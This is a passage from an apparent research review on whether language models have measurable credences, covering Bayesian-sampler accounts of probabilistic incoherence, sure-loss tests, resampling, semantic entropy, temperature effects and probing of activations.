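The other rival explanation is that the model habitually answers near 0.5. As the table above shows, a model that always answered 0.5 would produce the pattern of identities without judging anything. Zhu and Griffiths mention this possibility and reply that models, like people, rarely give the same answer to everything. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) provide better evidence in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight model from Google, about thousands of dice events with known probabilities.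 Its answers correlated with the true probabilities at 0.80 and 0.73 on two sets of questions, which a fixed answer could not achieve.

In the same experiment, the answers for an event and its complement added up to a sum that differed from 1 by about 0.13 on average. This does not refute the Bayesian sampler, because the figure ignores whether each sum was above or below 1. For an event with even odds, the sums from a person who drew five fresh samples for each question, with β = 1, would differ from 1 by 0.18 on average, although the differences would cancel out in the long run.

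A partial habit is much harder to rule out. Suppose a model always moves its answer one fifth of the way from p toward 0.5, because hedged answers sound reasonable. It gives 0.18 for an event with a probability of 0.10. The Bayesian sampler's average is the same with d = 0.1, so no test based on averages can tell the two apart. Variance can help rule out one version of the habit, in which the model sometimes answers 0.5 and otherwise answers p. Those answers vary most for events near 0 or 1 and hardly at all for events near 0.5, the reverse of the sampler's arch. But a model that hedges by the same fraction every time, with some variation from token sampling, could still produce an arch.

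Not all models hedge. Kamath and colleagues found that models tended to avoid the middle of the scale, and one of the answers in Jhang's experiment was only 2%. The evidence from forecasting is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, found that moving the system's forecasts further from 50% made them more accurate. The correction multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.70 into 0.81. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to another set of forecasts and made them slightly worse, raising the average squared error by 1.7%. The correction also made the probabilities of events and their negations, which should sum to 1, less consistent, raising the squared error in those sums by 61%.

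Even when the correction helps, it shows only that the forecasts were too cautious compared with what happened. The sampling theories are about a different gap, between a model's answers and its own underlying probabilities.

### Incoherence at temperature 0

If incoherence came only from randomness in choosing tokens, it should largely disappear at temperature 0, which removes that randomness. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths reported that answers were only slightly more coherent at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. They dropped this comparison from the later version but still reported that no model was perfectly coherent.

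In the Bayesian sampler, incoherence comes from chance differences between samples and from the correction with a prior. Temperature 0 removes the obvious source of chance differences, but a fixed correction could remain. The results therefore fit a model that moves its answers toward 0.5 by a fixed rule, and they give no particular reason to think it draws samples.

A defender of sampling could reply that the network does something equivalent to drawing a few samples while it processes the prompt. The same prompt would always produce the same "samples", so the model would repeat its answer. A different question about the same events would produce different samples, so the two answers might be inconsistent. Repeating the prompt could not test this idea, but rewording the question might, because a new wording should change the samples.

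A model can repeat the same incoherent probabilities even at higher temperatures. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b for the probabilities of 14 related outcomes for a stock's next daily return. They asked each question five times at temperature 1, and the model gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. Averaging the five answers to each question made the probabilities only modestly more coherent.

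### Two routes to one probability

Potash's 2026 study, *Latent Coherence*, comes closest to the rewording test, although Potash did not design it to test the Bayesian sampler. It checks the law of total probability, illustrated at the start by the report on a careful or careless source. A model gives a direct probability for a claim X. In separate calls, it gives the probability of each possible state of a hidden fact and the probability of X in each state. Multiplying the two probabilities for each state and adding the products gives the decomposed answer, which should equal the direct one.

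Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some items described news sources with track records, and others gave an inspection log for a faulty pump or a table of counts. The rest used claims made of several linked parts, with invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Some items stated every probability, while others used only words such as "usually". Every item had an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

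He measured the gap between the two answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

To separate wording noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked 60 items in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose the three gaps for one item are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. They average zero, so the model is unstable on that item but not consistently incoherent. If the gaps are +0.5, +0.3 and +0.4, a gap of about 0.4 persists. Across all items, he calculated

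noise² = average variance of the gaps across the three wordings

persistent² = average of (mean gap)² − noise²/3

The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy gaps is still noisy.

| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Average gap, log-odds | Wording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
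| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap in log-odds and nearly the same wording noise. After averaging three wordings, a perfectly coherent model with GLM's noise would show typical gaps of 0.31, and GLM's were only slightly larger, at about 0.33. A perfectly coherent model with Gemini's noise would show typical gaps of 0.29, but Gemini's were about 0.40. The data therefore establish persistent incoherence for Gemini but not for GLM, though they don't establish that Gemini has more of it, because the two intervals overlap.

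Potash asked each wording only once, so what he calls rewording noise also includes ordinary variation between runs. The three wordings are also very similar, so a gap that persists across them might still disappear with more thorough rephrasing.

The gaps were close to zero on the tables of counts and on the source and pump items that stated every probability, all of which needed only a calculation. On linked claims that stated every probability, the average gap ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Haiku. Gaps were largest on the linked claims with verbal descriptions, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item, with no consistent direction. On average, Haiku's direct answers were slightly higher than its decomposed ones, while Gemini's were slightly lower.

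Large gaps were a warning that answers may be inaccurate. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. But a user can't tell from the size of the gap which answer to trust. On items with large gaps, the decomposed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

Some errors had nothing to do with sampling. One question was how often batteries would keep their capacity if a lab charged all of them slowly. The correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek answered a different question: its 0.6735 is exactly the success rate among the batteries the lab had actually charged slowly. It still got every part of the decomposed answer right. GLM made the same kind of mistake on this question.

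Longer reasoning did not make models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. This counts against equating written reasoning with mental sampling, since more samples should bring the two answers closer together. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 pieces of reasoning and found that 90 considered other ways things could turn out, but a model can list several possibilities without using them as a sample to estimate a frequency.

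### What the Bayesian sampler predicts here

Potash suggests that the lack of a common direction points to each model's training rather than a shared rule of thumb. That lack does not rule out the Bayesian sampler, even though the sampler is a shared rule. The following calculation, which is new and not one of Potash's results, shows why.

Suppose the hidden fact has two possible states, z₁ and z₂. Assume that the model makes each judgment independently and that the same shrinkage constant d applies to all of them. The formula from the ice and frost example then says that the decomposed answer exceeds the direct one, on average, by

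d(1−2d) × [P(X|z₁) + P(X|z₂) − 2P(X)]

If q is the probability of z₁, the part in square brackets equals (1−2q) × [P(X|z₁) − P(X|z₂)]. The decomposed answer is therefore too high when X is more probable in the less likely state, and too low when it is more probable in the more likely state. The two answers agree when the states are equally likely.

| Item | P(z₁) | P(X given z₁) | P(X given z₂) | P(X) | Predicted excess with d = 0.1, percentage points |
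|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potash's item on a factory closure | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.31 | −1.0 |
| Potash's item on a publisher | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.46 | +0.2 |
| Invented item | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 | +3.4 |
| The same item with the states' probabilities swapped | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | −3.4 |

So a single d can produce gaps in both directions, which average out across items if the items are balanced. Item-specific incoherence counts against probability theory plus noise, which predicts that the two routes agree on average for every item, but it does not by itself refute the Bayesian sampler.

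A more serious difficulty is that the predicted gaps are small. The factor d(1−2d) can never exceed 1/8, so the predicted gap on the factory item is at most 1.6 percentage points. Gemini's persistent incoherence of 0.28 corresponds to about seven points near 50%. A gap that large would require the part in square brackets to be at least 0.56. Few items are likely to be so lopsided, so a single shared d probably explains only a small part of Gemini's or Haiku's incoherence.

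The same arithmetic means that coherent answers are only limited evidence that a model does not pull its answers toward 0.5. A model with d = 0.1 could have gaps as small as GPT-6.1 Sol's average of 1.5 points on many of these items.

The pump items are more informative because they have three possible faults. A model that pulls each fault's probability toward 0.5 will give three probabilities that sum to 1 + d on average. If each fault gives the pump a 50% chance of failing, the decomposed answer will exceed the direct one by d/2. On the pump items with verbal descriptions, six of the seven models had average gaps of 0.04 to 0.11 in log-odds, or about one to three percentage points. This suggests d was no higher than about 0.02 to 0.06 for these models, which is at most the lower end of the values Sundh and colleagues estimated for people.

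One could add to the account that a model uses fewer samples for conjunctions, as Zhu and colleagues suppose people do. The linked claims are conjunctions, and they were usually improbable enough that using fewer samples would raise the direct answer if each part was uncertain. Haiku's direct answers were higher than its decomposed ones on many of these items, but Gemini's were lower. Potash has released his data, so a researcher could check whether the direction of each gap follows the formula, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

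### Sure losses on forecasting questions

Real forecasting questions rarely have known probabilities, but a model's answers can still be inconsistent in a way that would guarantee a loss if it bet on them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* used 30 groups of questions about events such as elections and share prices. Ten groups paired an event with its negation, ten raised or lowered a threshold in steps, and ten described the same event in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered the questions in separate conversations and then in one continuous dialogue.

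In separate conversations, Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. If a ticket pays 1 when its outcome occurs, anyone who bought both tickets at those prices would pay 1.05 and collect 1. Gemini also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region by a certain date, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Selling a ticket on the 70% threshold and buying one on the 75% threshold at those prices guarantees a loss of at least 0.20.

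Such violations occurred in more than half the groups for almost every combination of model and rule. However, the test counts a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of fifty. The researchers chose this deliberately, reasoning that a bettor can turn any sure loss into a large one by raising the stakes, but it also makes harmless variation count as a failure. For example, if a Bayesian sampler draws five samples for each question about an event with even odds, its answers for the event and its negation add up to exactly 1 only 25% of the time, although their sum is 1 on average. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so we cannot tell from the high violation rates how much of the incoherence is persistent.

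Some of the paired wordings are not quite equivalent either. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so different answers are reasonable.

Within one dialogue, the share of groups with violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma. The researchers infer that these models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. One would expect the same result if the models simply adjusted each new answer to fit the numbers already in the dialogue.

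Andrews and Sarkar measure the size of an incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This equals the smallest amount for which the answers can all be made coherent by moving each by no more than that amount. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return and 0.8167 to the combined range. The parts add up to 0.0334 less than the whole, and spreading the bets evenly over the three answers guarantees a profit of 0.011 per unit staked. The Bayesian sampler predicts the opposite error on average, with the parts adding up to more than the whole.

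Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of answers coherent would therefore take adjustments of about 0.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and about 20 for Mistral. Accuracy varied far less, but more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Putting all 14 questions in one prompt made gpt-oss-120b's answers almost perfectly coherent. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing questions with a weaker logical connection made the answers less coherent.

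Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70% or that the user's "gut" put the probability at around 70%, could increase the incoherence tenfold. If such a remark draws every answer toward 0.7, the answers for an event and its complement will add up to more than 1. A Bayesian sampler with an asymmetric prior would make the same error, but so would a model whose answers merely shift toward a nearby number.

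## Repeated questioning: reading a credence from the spread of answers

A language model's answer depends partly on chance, so researchers often ask a model the same question many times and study the spread of its answers. The spread gives some indication of whether an answer is right, but reading a credence from it requires assumptions about how the model produces its answers.

### Three measures

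Keeling and Street distinguish three ways of measuring a model's confidence. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. If a model answers "75%" when asked how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the researcher takes its credence to be 0.75.

Researchers can also give the network a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability it assigns to "True" as the next token. This takes only one run, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

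The remaining method is resampling. The researcher asks the AI "Who directed Fight Club?" in 100 separate conversations and counts the answers. If 95 of them name David Fincher, the estimated credence that Fincher directed it is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40. Researchers can also combine methods, for example by asking the AI to state its credence as a number 100 times and averaging the replies.

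### Self-consistency

Resampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason step by step, sampled many pieces of reasoning for each question, and kept the most common final answer. One question was how far a cyclist travelled between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two sampled pieces of reasoning reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. The method relies on mistaken reasoning producing more varied answers than correct reasoning does.

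Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per question from Google's PaLM 540B and took the most common answer, which raised its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of the solution's text, adjusted for length, made almost no difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The share of votes for the winning answer, however, correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty.

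### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers or option letters. With free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to check whether one answer implied another. Two answers that implied each other went into the same group. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

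entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

In the simplest version, p(group) is the share of answers that fall in the group. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten mean Paris, and 2.30 if no two mean the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well low entropy picked out correct answers. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping and 0.70 for a method based on the probability of the token for "True".

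The method can group answers incorrectly. One model was asked when a British television service was launched, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Entropy also describes the whole question, not any particular answer. It would still be 0.80 if Lyon had been the answer given seven times. A credence in a proposition has to come from the share of answers in that proposition's group.

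### Does agreement still predict correctness?

Semantic entropy did less well in a more recent comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 methods on 17 datasets, using five sampled answers per question. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 for four Llama and Qwen models. A single stated confidence scored 0.62 to 0.68. Asking the model whether its own answer was true and reading the token probability scored 0.68 to 0.77.

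Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 model answers collected by students on a graduate computing course, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from a mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but were no more accurate. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

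A smaller check on Claude models gave a similar result. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of three models but not the most accurate. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Companies have since replaced all these models, and Ding suspects that a few questions have the wrong answer marked as correct.

Some of the agreement among a model's repeated answers to a multiple-choice question reflects an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%.

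Stated confidence has improved enough to compete with agreement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two models on 100 trivia questions. One stated number scored 0.96 and 0.94 for the two models, while agreement with three extra answers scored 0.77 and 0.79. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could change these scores considerably. In Ding's own comparison, on 50 science questions, agreement scored slightly higher, with a wide margin of error.

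Averaging the agreement score and the mean stated confidence works better than using either measure alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using three models that reason at length and 17 tasks. The table gives the AUROC.

| Measure | Answers per question | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
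| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining the spread of answers with the stated numbers worked better with two answers than either measure alone did with eight, so the two measures must carry partly different information. If each were a good reading of a single credence, combining them should add much less.

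All these tests check whether a method predicts correctness, which is not the same as measuring credence. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency is a good sign of a high credence. GPT-4.1's repeated errors might likewise show that the model is overconfident, not that the measure is faulty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on common misconceptions, where it scored only 0.58, and concludes that the method detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that self-consistency tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but notes that it is not itself a probability of being correct.

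### Why a frequency need not be a credence

Suppose a model has an underlying probability of 0.7 for some claim. Each time someone asks, it draws R internal samples and answers "yes" if most of them support the claim. With one sample, it says "yes" 70% of the time. With three, the chance that at least two support the claim is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

This arithmetic explains why people who imagine several outcomes press the better button at a rate higher than its chance of success. It also means that quite different underlying probabilities can produce the same frequency.

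| Internal samples per answer (R) | How often the model says "yes" if p = 0.7 | Value of p that would give 84% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.70 |

A researcher who sees 84% "yes" cannot recover p without knowing R. Repeating the question more times gives a more exact frequency but no information about how many samples lie behind each answer.

A model could also always give the answer it finds more probable, which is the best strategy in the button task. It would then give the same answer every time, whether its credence was 0.7 or 0.99.

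### Correcting an average

Asking for a number avoids the majority problem, because the model can express 0.7 directly. But on the sampling theories the average number is also off, by a predictable amount. The average judgment is (1−2d)p + d, where d is the shrinkage constant. Solving for p gives

p = (average − d) / (1 − 2d)

If d is 0.1 and a model's answers average 0.66, the underlying probability is (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7.

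The correction assumes that every answer is pulled toward 0.5 in the same proportion. It fails if the pull is toward some other value, or if the model uses fewer samples for some questions than for others. It also needs the right d, since the same average gives 0.68 when d is 0.05 and 0.77 when d is 0.2. An average below d or above 1−d would imply a probability below 0 or above 1, which is a sign that the value of d or the whole model is wrong.

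In principle, researchers could estimate d from the mean-variance curve that Sundh and colleagues used for people. They would ask a model many questions, each many times, and find the mean m and the variance of the answers to each question. Under the Bayesian sampler, plotting the variance against m(1−m) gives a straight line with a slope of 1/N and an intercept of −d(1−d)/N. If the slope is 0.2 and the intercept is −0.018, then N is 5 and d(1−d) is 0.018/0.2 = 0.09, so d is 0.1.

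This works only if the pull comes after the sampling, because misread samples leave the curve unchanged. The method also fails when a model gives the same figure every time, as gpt-oss-120b usually did in Andrews and Sarkar's test, because there is no line to fit. Temperature and rounding are a further problem because they change the variance without changing what the model represents.

Probabilistic identities with one surplus positive term give a second estimate of d, which can be used to check the first. If the two estimates disagree, the correction has no clear justification. Even a justified correction may be small. Potash's pump items suggested a d of no more than about 0.02 to 0.06 for six of seven recent models, and correcting with those values raises an average of 0.66 to at most 0.68.

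### Temperature and truncation

Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three measures reliably tracks a model's credences, even if the model has them. They object to relying on a single stated number because chance determines which number the model gives. They find it more plausible to infer a credence from the distribution of 100 such reports, so that if almost all of them lie between 93% and 97%, the inferred credence is near 0.95.

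But the distribution of answers depends on settings the user can change, such as the temperature. Any credences presumably lie in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which these settings don't change. If a model chooses between "Yes" and "No" with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes it say "Yes" 84% of the time. Taking the majority of five samples at the original temperature would give "Yes" about as often. *HACK* (2025) reports that when the temperature for Mistral models fell from 1 to 0.5, more of their wrong answers counted as certain under semantic entropy.

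Truncation has a similar effect. Many systems draw only from the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds p. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for "Yes", 0.20 for "No" and 0.10 for everything else. With top-p at 0.85, only "Yes" and "No" remain, and "Yes" comes up 78% of the time. With top-p at 0.60, "Yes" comes up every time.

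As a partial answer, Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the value normally used in training, and no truncation (top-p set to 1). The frequencies then reflect the probabilities the network learned. Few of the experiments above meet both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but set top-p to 0.9 and top-k to 50, and Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. These settings make the frequencies harder to interpret as credences, though this is not a flaw in work that aims only to predict errors.

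Even a temperature of 1 is not clearly neutral for a modern chatbot. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Ding notes that this further training can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. The frequencies at a temperature of 1 then also reflect the later training, and one would need a reason to think they still reveal the model's credences.

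### From tokens to propositions

Token probabilities avoid the randomness of sampling, but we still need a principle that relates the probability of a piece of text to a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street consider three such principles and reject them all. Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model assigns 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to equivalents such as "Sure", 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.20 to "Probably", and 0.05 to irrelevant words such as "triangle".

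| Principle | The credence is | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | "Sure" affirms the same proposition |
| Additive | the total for "Yes" and its equivalents | 0.60 | Affirmations and denials add up to only 0.75 |
| Normalised | affirmations divided by affirmations plus denials | 0.80 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the proposition |

The objection to the simple principle matters in practice. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models and added up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 when the model settled on its answer.

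The normalised principle excludes the answer "triangle" because that answer expresses no view about the proposition. "Probably" does express a view, so it should count, but it adds a second scale, since the answer itself expresses a degree of confidence, separate from how often it is given. One could average the answers, scoring "Yes" as 1, "Probably" as 0.75 and "No" as 0, but the score of 1 is arbitrary because people say yes to many things they aren't certain of.

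Telling the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" would make the three results nearly equal. It would also turn the measure into a forced choice, in which a probability of 0.84 for "Yes" could again be compatible with different credences. And any principle based on one prompt gives special status to that prompt's wording.

This critique weakens resampling less than the other measures, but Keeling and Street think resampling lacks a foundation. Nobody has described a mechanism that would make a model's credences show up as frequencies, even at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, and other mechanisms could produce the same frequencies. If 30% of the people who write about a subject repeat a myth, a model that imitates writers in proportion will repeat it 30% of the time, even if its other behaviour strongly suggests that it represents the myth as false. The sampling theories supply a mechanism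 for people, but token sampling is not obviously the same process.

### Recovering a prior by iteration

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assume that GPT-4 answers by drawing at random from a posterior, the distribution that results from combining its prior with the information in the prompt. If so, a chain of questions can reveal the prior.

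To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, researchers told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again in a new prompt, and repeated this for 12 rounds. They ran 100 such chains and took the final predictions as samples from the prior.

A smaller example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's prior probability that a café is good is 0.75, and under the model good cafés are full on 80% of evenings and bad ones on 30%. By Bayes' rule, its probability for "good" is 0.89 if the café was full and 0.46 if it was not. We pick a random evening at a bad café, tell the model whether the café was full, and have it guess "good" with the matching probability. We then pick the next evening from a good or bad café, according to its guess, and repeat. The chance that it guesses "good" is 0.59 in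 the first round, 0.72 in the second and 0.74 in the third, and it settles at the prior of 0.75 regardless of the starting point.

GPT-4's priors for lifespans, film takings, baking times and other everyday quantities peaked at about the same values as people's. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths also used the method on questions where a model may refuse to give a forecast if asked directly. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. The share of final answers before a given year could serve as a credence that the event will happen by then.

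They checked one set of priors against GPT-4's other judgments. For judgments about how strongly a protein switches a gene on, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's answers only slightly better than a flat prior did (correlations of 0.86 and 0.85). For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the flat one, although the flat prior had a marginally smaller typical error.

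Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method depends on GPT-4 behaving roughly like a Bayesian who samples. If the model in the café example always gave the more probable answer instead of drawing at random, the chain would settle at 0.60, not 0.75. The assumption also matters in a chain about coin flips, where GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and its estimate was used to generate the next ten. The estimates drifted toward 0 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as a U-shaped prior like people's. But the estimates would drift this way too if the model just repeated the share of heads it had last seen, because once ten heads or ten tails come up, every later round repeats them.

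### Rewording the question

Repeating a question in the same words cannot show how much the wording affects the answers. In Meyer and colleagues' test, switching between equivalent prompts changed a model's stated confidence in a fixed answer by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added paraphrases of the question and a more stable way of grouping answers to semantic entropy, and detected errors better than earlier methods.

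It is more efficient to spread repetitions over several wordings. If the wording shifts answers with a standard deviation of 0.06 and random sampling adds 0.10, then the typical error from these two sources is

√(0.06²/wordings + 0.10²/total answers)

Asking a question a hundred times in one wording leaves an error of 0.061 in the estimated credence, nearly all of it due to the wording. Spreading the hundred answers evenly over ten wordings reduces the error to 0.021.

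Rewording also helps to sort a model's errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. For about 62% of the errors, the model answered correctly under at least one variant. For another 36%, it never answered correctly or expressed doubt. For the remaining 2%, it never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once. Ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable results. Kim and colleagues call the 36% "confabulations", a word Farquhar and colleagues had used for almost the opposite kind of error, arbitrary ones that change from run to run.

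The 62% does not mean that voting across paraphrases would correct most errors. Among the questions each model sometimes answered correctly, Gemma answered the median question correctly in only 17% of its paraphrases, and Llama in 13%. At those rates, the right answer would win a vote only if each wrong answer appeared even less often.

Kim and colleagues then added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The share of what they call confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and on nearly all the questions that made up the difference, a model now expressed uncertainty at least once. Many of the persistent errors had therefore come from models that could express doubt but had not been invited to. This is another reason not to equate how a model answers under a forced choice with its credence.

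### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging several forecasts of the same event improves on a typical single forecast. Suppose two runs of a model give 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the squared error of the averaged forecast, 0.7, is 0.09. The gain of 0.01 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and this holds for any number of runs, whether or not the event happens. Averaging therefore helps more when the runs disagree more, and makes no difference when they are identical.

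Del and colleagues found a similar pattern on exam questions. Averaging stated confidence over eight runs raised the AUROC by 0.10 in mathematics but by only 0.04 or 0.05 in other subjects. Outside mathematics, most of the gain came from the first five runs. The AUROC measures only whether right answers rank above wrong ones, so these gains do not show that the confidence values themselves became more accurate.

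Averaging removes only variation around the model's own average. Repeating a prompt reduces the effect of random token sampling, and rewording it reduces the effect of phrasing. Shuffling the answer options also tends to cancel a preference for certain positions. Averaging more answers does not remove a pull toward 0.5 or the persistent incoherence that Potash measured in some models.

Averaging also does not remove mistakes that the model makes every time. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the extra answers all agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. *Semantic Energy* (2025) tries to address this by using the network's raw scores, which can differ between two questions even when the sampled answers to each question all agree. Where semantic entropy indicated confidence, this improved the AUROC by more than 13% on average.

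Adding answers from other models helps only if those models make different mistakes. Ding found 14 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and the models chose the same wrong option on ten of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picked each option.

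## Evidence from activations and from choices

According to the sampling theories, incoherent answers come from a coherent underlying state. Answers alone can't confirm this for a language model, because a habit of hedging, an imitation of human estimates and a small sample can all produce the same numbers. But if the model has an underlying probability, the network should represent it in some form while processing a question, and that probability should influence the model's choices as well as its reports.

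### Reading a network with a probe

As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small separate model, often a simple classifier, that learns to predict something from some of these numbers, such as whether the sentence the network has just read is true. The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

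They also give a practical reason for examining a model's activations. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts to encourage them to report their real credences, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and edit every activation in an open network, which nobody can do with a brain.

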